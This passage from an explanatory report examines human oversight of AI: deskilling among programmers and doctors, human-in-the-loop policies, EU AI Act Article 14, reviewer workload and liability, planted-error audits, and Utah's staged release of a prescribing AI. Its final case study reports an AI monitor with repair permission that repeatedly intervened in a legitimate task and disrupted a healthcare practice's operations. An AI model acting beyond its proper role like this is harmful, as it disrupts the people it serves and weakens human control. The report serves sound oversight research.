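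With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced websites as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but they scored lower on the questions. A teacher or manager who looked only at the websites would have missed this difference in understanding.

Scores also varied with how students used the agent. Those who let its edits through automatically averaged 62% on the questions, compared with 78% for those who accepted changes file by file. Students who pasted the task's requirements into the prompt averaged 65%, compared with 74% for those who translated them into programming terms. These groups were small and overlapping. The students who accepted changes file by file also knew more to begin with, yet they still scored below the chatbot group's average. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, so asking for explanations did not guarantee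 understanding.

The questions partly tested memory, because students couldn't reopen their files as a programmer at work could. The agent group also did not do clearly worse on questions about how changing a snippet would affect the website, which may be closest to what a reviewer needs to know. The experiment is good evidence that students who used the agent knew less about their code, but it did not test whether they would miss a bug in it.

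The students knew they understood less with the agent but still preferred it. One student rarely reviewed its changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

### Learning a new skill with AI

A programmer who doesn't understand a program can study it later, but only if they have learned enough to do so. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI interferes with that learning. The study recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

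The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The largest gap was on debugging, the skill people need to find mistakes in an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Screen recordings also showed six ways of using the assistant, with very different quiz results.

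| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
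| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in the last three rows learned about as much as those without AI, or more. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The best result comes from only two people. The researchers also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which may have discouraged people from studying the AI's code.

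Longer studies of schoolchildren have found similar results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well they accounted for other differences between students.

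An organisation might not notice for years that its newer staff are learning less. Suppose a firm has 20 reviewers who each catch 60% of an AI's errors. Two retire each year, and their replacements, who trained with AI, each catch 30%. After five years the average has fallen to 45%, although nobody has lost any skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data companies now collect on AI use mostly record how people apply skills they already have, and rarely whether they are forming new ones. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because controlled experiments are small and large datasets don't measure learning.

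### Giving up sooner

Checking an answer also takes persistence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then lost it without warning for the last three. The other group never had it. Participants could skip any problem and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

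| Last three problems | Right, after AI help | Right, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could meet that cutoff by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment screened everyone with a test before the AI appeared. The gap in right answers shrank to 6 points but remained statistically significant, while the gap in skipping could be due to chance.

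In the second experiment, 61% of the people given AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done similarly well on the initial test, but people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't establish that asking for hints protected their skill.

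Adults are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. People who relied on the AI had also practised less than the others. Either effect might wear off quickly, and the researchers tested people only immediately after removing the AI. If the changed sense of time lasts, it could affect oversight, because a reviewer used to instant answers may abandon a slow check. But the participants were solving problems, not checking an AI's work, so the experiments don't test this.

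### Doctors who use AI for months

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting software in late 2021. The software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

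Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without the software, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

This was an observational study, meaning that the researchers recorded what happened without controlling who was exposed to AI and when. It can show that detection fell after the software arrived, but not that the software caused the fall, because other things had also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients were also different. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex,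 but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured, such as how rushed the doctors were.

A comparison with similar centres that did not use the software would have helped identify the cause. If detection there had also fallen by 6 points, the cause would probably have been something that affected all the centres. If it had stayed at 28%, the case against AI would be much stronger.

Two other figures in the study make the loss of skill less certain. On days with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had it, though such software usually raises detection. A change in caseload or patient mix may therefore have lowered detection on all days. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, also did not change.

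In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor who expects the software to point out polyps may search less carefully even when it is off. That would still harm patients, but the doctor could correct a habit faster than regain a lost skill.

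A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
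|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because the experienced doctors' results are consistent with a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors practised for an average of 17 months between the first and last phases, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

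AI may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained without it. But they used past records of only six doctors, so differences in the doctors' ability could easily explain the result.

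### Skills that people can afford to lose

Losing a skill is not always a problem. Few people now do long division by hand, and they rarely need to. A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist said that machines have deskilled people in thousands of small ways, mostly to society's benefit, but he thought a machine that could weaken attention and reason was something new.

Losing a skill is safer when people will notice the resulting errors without it. A programmer can forget how to spell a command because the program will fail at once if the AI gets it wrong. But if the AI writes code that runs and deletes the wrong customers' records, someone has to understand the code to find the mistake. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction when they left code writing out of their quiz, since a programmer can fix syntax errors with a quick search.

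It also matters whether people will have to work without the AI. A hospital that loses its network for a day needs doctors who can still find polyps on their own. But if people would never correct the AI on a task even with their skills intact, keeping those skills won't make the results more accurate when the AI is in use.

### Designs that keep people in practice

The simplest way to preserve practice is to give hints instead of answers. In a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse alone than students who had practised without it. A tutoring version that guided students step by step largely prevented this harm. Balepur and colleagues' chatbot experiment provides similar evidence for programming, but the chatbot's users completed less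 of the first task. Hints work only if people accept them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners, and notes that people may turn to an unrestricted AI.

Maier and colleagues tried to change how often people asked AI for full answers while keeping those answers available. In their experiment, 704 adults in the UK practised fractions and then took a test alone. The AI offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only on request. After each exercise, some participants saw a short message about how they had used the AI, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice in the next exercise. These participants asked for fewer full answers and scored about 66% on the test, compared with 60% for those who used the AI without the messages. A group that practised without AI scored 65%,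 so the messages seem to have offset the harm from using AI without making it better than practice without AI.

In the same experiment, some participants earned 10 points for a right answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. The researchers found no evidence that this changed how often people asked for answers or how well they did on the test. The points had no cash value, so a reward that mattered more to people might have worked. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles did ask for more help when it cost them less.

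People can also learn from finding out which answers were right. Berger and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and had case-by-case results from three of them. In those three, participants learned to follow a more accurate AI over time when the cases contained useful clues about whom to trust, but not otherwise. This is evidence that people can learn when to rely on an AI, which is different from learning to do the task themselves.

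People in many jobs get only part of the feedback they need. A doctor who removes a polyp learns from the laboratory what it was, but gets no report about a polyp they missed. Without such feedback, even regular practice may not be enough. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people checked claims with AI over several weeks. Participants did better with its help, but their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show that the AI caused the decline.

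Regular work without AI is the most obvious remedy for deskilling, but little direct evidence supports it. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, and their detection rate on those examinations fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating days did not prevent it. Unaided work is also hard to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

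Unaided practice also has a drawback for patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than they had before it, and patients would lose some of that benefit on every day without the software. A hospital could instead have doctors practise on recordings of past examinations in which experts have marked every polyp. The doctors would learn what they had missed, and the hospital could track, without risk to patients, whether their detection was getting worse.

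## What a person in the loop needs in order to matter

Reviewers who keep their skills can still miss an AI's mistakes if they have no time to look for them, and they can't fix the mistakes they find if they have no power to act. Many laws and policies require a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves what an automated system does, but don't require anyone to check whether that person changes any results.

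### Does required review make flawed systems acceptable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the checking the policies expect of them. Second, because the policies assume that they can, a government may adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and present the reviewer as the safeguard.

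Suppose 40 of every 100 people flagged by fraud-detection software are innocent. A benefits agency would normally reject the software, but it adopts it because officials will review every case. If the officials clear only 5 of the 40, the promise of review has led to 35 false accusations that the agency would not otherwise have made. The agency and the software company can then blame the officials.

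Green would replace this approach with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that reviewers are often ineffective, but point out that correcting errors is only one of nine roles a person might have. Others include giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it, treating the affected person with respect, and taking over when the system breaks down. Someone accused of fraud may need an official to hear their side, even if officials are no more accurate than the software on average.

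Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud without human review. The system sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of the people it flagged never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

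The reviewers may have done better than the 44% error rate suggests. Of every 100 automatic accusations, 93 were false and 7 true. If reviewers had started with the same mix of cases and kept all 7 true accusations, they would have reached a 44% error rate by letting through only 5 or 6 of the 93 false ones. But nobody assigned cases to review at random, so the reviewed cases may have been stronger from the start. Green's objection still applies, because a system whose accusations are wrong nearly half the time even after review should probably not be in use.

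The other roles can also become a pretence. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding an official might therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if the official changes nothing, which is what Green fears. The argument from accountability and appeal is strongest when the official can hear new facts and reverse the decision.

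### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to stop the system with a button or similar control.

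The supplier must also enable the people overseeing the system to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows some exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

These duties do not apply yet. A regulation signed on 8 July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as biometric identification. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

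The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too much on suppliers, because automation bias also depends on the setting where people use a system. A supplier can add a warning to the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist must read in an hour. The analysis also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of automation bias. A court can check whether a training course mentioned it, but not whether a reviewer had it in mind while approving a particular case.

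Awareness may not be enough. AI training did not seem to protect physicians in the planted-error trial. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings about an algorithm's limitations, like those Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires, had little effect. Article 14 does not require reviewers to catch any particular share of errors.

### Information and time

Reviewers can add most when they know something the AI doesn't. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment, assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate. Similarly, an official reviewing a fraud accusation can learn something new by phoning the accused, but probably not by rereading the file the software used.

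Reviewers also need accurate information about the system itself. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the instruments showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff took actions that uncovered the core, and it partly melted. They could not have learned the water level by watching the control panel more carefully.

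Even a well-informed reviewer needs time. "Oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule," Green said, as quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*. Suppose a proper check takes six minutes, but a reviewer has to approve 240 cases in an eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes per case. A reviewer who checks 80 cases properly and approves the other 160 unread will miss every error in two thirds of the work.

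A trial in a busy emergency department shows how AI use can change under these conditions. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which appeared in Nature Medicine. The four-week trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, and doctors in one unit could use SHAKED, a system built on several language models. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

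Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% (95% interval 17% to 38%) with each extra hour on shift. If a doctor starts a shift with a 60% chance of using the system and the effect is the same every hour, the chance falls to about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That could explain why use fell within a shift, but not why it fell over four weeks, since doctors presumably rested between shifts. They may have lost interest in a new tool or learned when it was worth opening. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they chose to use it where it would help.

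A tired doctor may work without an AI if using it means opening a separate program, but may accept its answer without checking if the answer is already on the screen. The trial supports the first prediction but did not test the second, because it measured how often doctors consulted an AI, not how well they checked one.

Low use is common even in less hectic settings. In a randomised trial in UK primary care, *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, clinicians used a web-based decision support tool for only 8.6% of eligible patients, although it took less than five minutes on average. Staff who saw only muscle and joint problems used it more than general practitioners, perhaps because they had more chances to make it a habit.

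The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends limiting how many cases reviewers handle in a shift. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also advises giving reviewers no other tasks during reviews and requiring breaks after demanding decisions.

### Authority and skill

A reviewer who finds an error must be able to change the result. The EDPS wants job descriptions to state that staff may override the system, and it wants staff to have the authority to halt the whole system without fear of punishment. Halting the system matters when one fault affects many people. If a software update makes an AI reject every application from one town, a reviewer who can only reverse decisions one by one will keep seeing the same mistake.

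Organisations sometimes give people responsibility without real control. In 2017, the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations by accident. The on-screen type showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman noticed the mix-up. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but Crootof and colleagues report that no one responsible for the technology faced any known consequences.

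The authority to overrule an AI doesn't by itself make decisions better. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied could overrule the algorithm whenever they liked, and most of them made worse decisions than the algorithm would have. An organisation should therefore find out whether its reviewers know something useful before encouraging them to overrule the AI more often.

Reviewers also need to know how the system can fail, which is different from being good at the underlying task. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system, and regulators found that Boeing had misled them about it. As a result, the training materials did not give pilots, who already knew how to fly, enough information about a system they might have to counteract.

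The EDPS recommends training reviewers on past failures, updating the review process whenever the system changes, and regularly testing how well staff decide without the system. These tests could reveal the loss of skill that some researchers suspect among doctors who use AI. But a reviewer might pass them and still accept the AI's mistakes when shown its answer.

### When disagreeing with the AI is risky

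A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may face a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research in NEJM AI that used simulated malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that caused permanent damage, and in another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

When the AI had flagged the condition, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. They sided with the patient less often when the AI, like the doctor, had found nothing, but Bettelheim doesn't give those figures. Jurors were also less likely to rule against the doctor when they learned the AI's error rate.

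The radiologist was wrong in both cases, so the study doesn't show that juries punish doctors for correctly overruling an AI. But a doctor can't know in advance which disagreements will turn out to be mistakes. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, 5 of which show disease, and a radiologist would correctly dismiss 80 of the 95 false alarms but wrongly dismiss one real case. Whether that is good for patients depends on the disease and the follow-up tests. For the radiologist, the 80 correct dismissals bring little reward, while the one mistake could bring a lawsuit. The doctor's safest choice is to order more tests for all 100 patients, in which case the human review of alarms achieves nothing.

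Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, worries about this kind of defensive medicine. Mock trials are an imperfect guide to real ones, and courts have decided few such cases. Still, doctors may change their behaviour for fear of liability, even if juries would treat them fairly. Emergency physicians interviewed for *Understanding acute vertigo in emergency care in a large London teaching hospital* wanted clear rules about who is responsible when a tool gets a diagnosis wrong. People in other professions may also respond to blame, as the bail judges seeking re-election seemed to do.

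Hospitals could reduce the pressure by recording the AI's false alarms. That record would help them manage the system, and the mock-jury results suggest it could also help a doctor explain to a court why overruling an alarm was reasonable. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. These laws would need careful wording, because protecting doctors only when they follow the AI would make disagreeing with it relatively riskier.

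### Measuring whether review works

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 2% wrong. That means 20 errors and 980 right answers. The correction rate is the share of the 20 errors that reviewers put right, and the overturn rate is the share of the 980 right answers that they wrongly change. After review,

errors left = 20 × (1 − correction rate) + 980 × overturn rate.

The table compares four reviewers, with figures rounded to whole cases.

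| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Corrects 50%, overturns 0.5% | 15 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Corrects 80%, overturns 3% | 45 | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| Overrides 15 cases at random | 15 | 0 | 15 | 35 |

The reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves more mistakes than the one who approves everything. There are so few errors to find that wrongly changing even a small share of the right answers can cancel the benefit. At this error rate, a reviewer who corrects half of the errors must leave at least 99% of the right answers alone to break even.

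Some errors do more harm than others, so the total number of errors is not always the right measure. If an uncorrected error is ten times as harmful as a wrongly overturned answer, the reviewer who catches 80% of errors prevents 160 units of harm and causes 29, for a net benefit of 131. The reviewer who catches 50% has a net benefit of only 95. An organisation therefore needs to know how often a reviewer catches errors and how often they overturn correct answers, and decide how to weigh the two.

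The number of overrides is much less informative. Two reviewers in the table each made 15 overrides, but one cut errors by a quarter and the other nearly doubled them. The EDPS suggests tracking both override frequency and error detection rate. Override frequency can help identify a reviewer who never disagrees, but you have to check the results to know whether the disagreements help.

Overturned answers are fairly easy to count. An organisation can send every override to a second expert who doesn't know which answer came from the AI, or wait for the outcome. Missed errors are harder to find because they are among the answers the reviewer accepted. The reviewer who corrects half the errors accepts 985 answers, 10 of them wrong. Auditors who check a random 10% of the accepted answers, the rate the EDPS gives as an example, will find one of those errors on average. About 35% of the time they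 will find none, and the reviewer will appear to have missed nothing. The organisation would have to combine many months of audits.

Another method is to plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. To keep errors rare, an organisation might add one to every 200 cases, which raises the error rate only from 2% to about 2.5%. Estimating a correction rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 planted errors, or about 19,000 cases. Twenty reviewers could cover these by handling about 1,000 cases each. Each reviewer would see only about five planted errors, so the result would describe the team but would be too imprecise to assess individual reviewers.

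Planted errors should be mistakes the AI has actually made, and the software must remove them before anyone acts on them. The EDPS recommends planting errors only where this doesn't affect the public or disrupt reviewers' work.

Even good review may take a lot of time. At six minutes per case, reviewing all 1,000 cases takes 100 hours. The reviewer who leaves 15 errors instead of 20 has worked 20 hours for each error avoided.

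### Sampling and appeals

An organisation could instead have experts study a random 100 of the 1,000 cases for half an hour each, five times as long per case, which would take 50 hours. They would see only about 2 of the 20 errors, so most of the people affected would get no help. But if an update raised the error rate to 10%, the sample would contain about 10 errors, and the organisation could stop the system before it harmed many more people. Sampling therefore works best when individual mistakes are tolerable or reversible. The organisation can also use a risk score, like the one in the Swedish breast-screening trial, to add human attention where it is most useful.

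Appeals also direct attention to likely errors. Suppose 10 of the 20 people whose cases the AI got wrong appeal, along with 40 people whose cases it got right. The official then hears 50 cases, and the AI was wrong in one in five of them, compared with one in 50 overall. People who appeal may also supply facts the AI never had. But appeals don't help people who don't know about the decision, as with MIDAS, or who don't know that it is wrong, such as a sick patient whom the AI has told they are healthy.

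### Staged release in Utah

Utah is testing a system in which doctors check an AI closely at first and less often later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't change the law, but together with an industry's regulator, it can adjust how a rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

One of these agreements lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10% of renewals.

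A state that let an AI write new prescriptions might want more stages. For example, a physician could approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a sample each week. The state could also limit the AI to a short list of low-risk treatments.

Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription, but a review afterwards can only limit the harm, and a weekly sample may miss the patient. The short list would protect every patient by limiting the damage a mistake can do, even if no physician sees the mistake.

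The early checks can find common faults but are likely to miss rare ones. If physicians find no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 100 renewals without a mistake, the limit is about 3%. A problem that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 22% chance of appearing in the first 250 cases. These calculations also assume that the physicians recognise every mistake, which is doubtful given the evidence on automation bias. Planting a few known errors in the early stage would test that assumption.

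Doctors disagree with the state about the risks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied to a letter that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed about the Doctronic agreement. The department presents the 12-month trials as a way to gather evidence before permanently changing the law. For that purpose, the state would also need to know how often physicians make mistakes on similar prescriptions, because an AI that errs in 1% of cases could be better or worse than the care it replaces.

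### Plans, tests and permissions for AI-written software

When AI produces work quickly, a person may be unable to check all of it. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite one developer whose team went from producing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. Someone who reads 300 lines an hour would need 50 hours to review 15,000.

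Their case study, from October 2026, describes a woman without formal training in software engineering who used agents to build a working platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled tasks such as scheduling, payroll and help with notes. She couldn't have judged the code by reading it, so she controlled the project in other ways. She approved the agent's plan before it wrote anything. Automatic tests and a separate reviewing agent then checked the code, and she tried each change in a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached real users until she approved it, and the coding agents had no access to real patients' data.

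This arrangement let her judge things she understood, such as whether a scheduling page worked, but it was weaker for things she couldn't see. Several monitors checked that backup steps had run, but not that anyone could restore the data from the backup. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result. If 90 of 100 scheduled checks run and 88 pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 98%, although only 88% of the scheduled checks passed.

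She learned to test her checks by recreating a known failure and seeing whether they caught it, much as one might plant an error to test a human reviewer. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with 84 items from established security standards and health-privacy rules and found that the checks covered 69. That is good coverage for someone without formal training, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure or that it had fewer faults than conventionally reviewed software. The study covers a single project, and the woman who ran it also helped create the process it assesses.

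Adding reviewing agents did not remove the need for human judgment. The reviewers came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they could have missed the same errors. For difficult decisions, she also asked models from several companies to answer separately. This reduces that risk, but she still had to choose between their recommendations.

The most serious incident came from a monitor that had permission to make repairs. It mistook a long-running but legitimate task for a failure and repeatedly tried to fix it, which disrupted the practice's operations. If the monitor had been limited to raising alarms, someone would have spent a few minutes investigating the same mistake.
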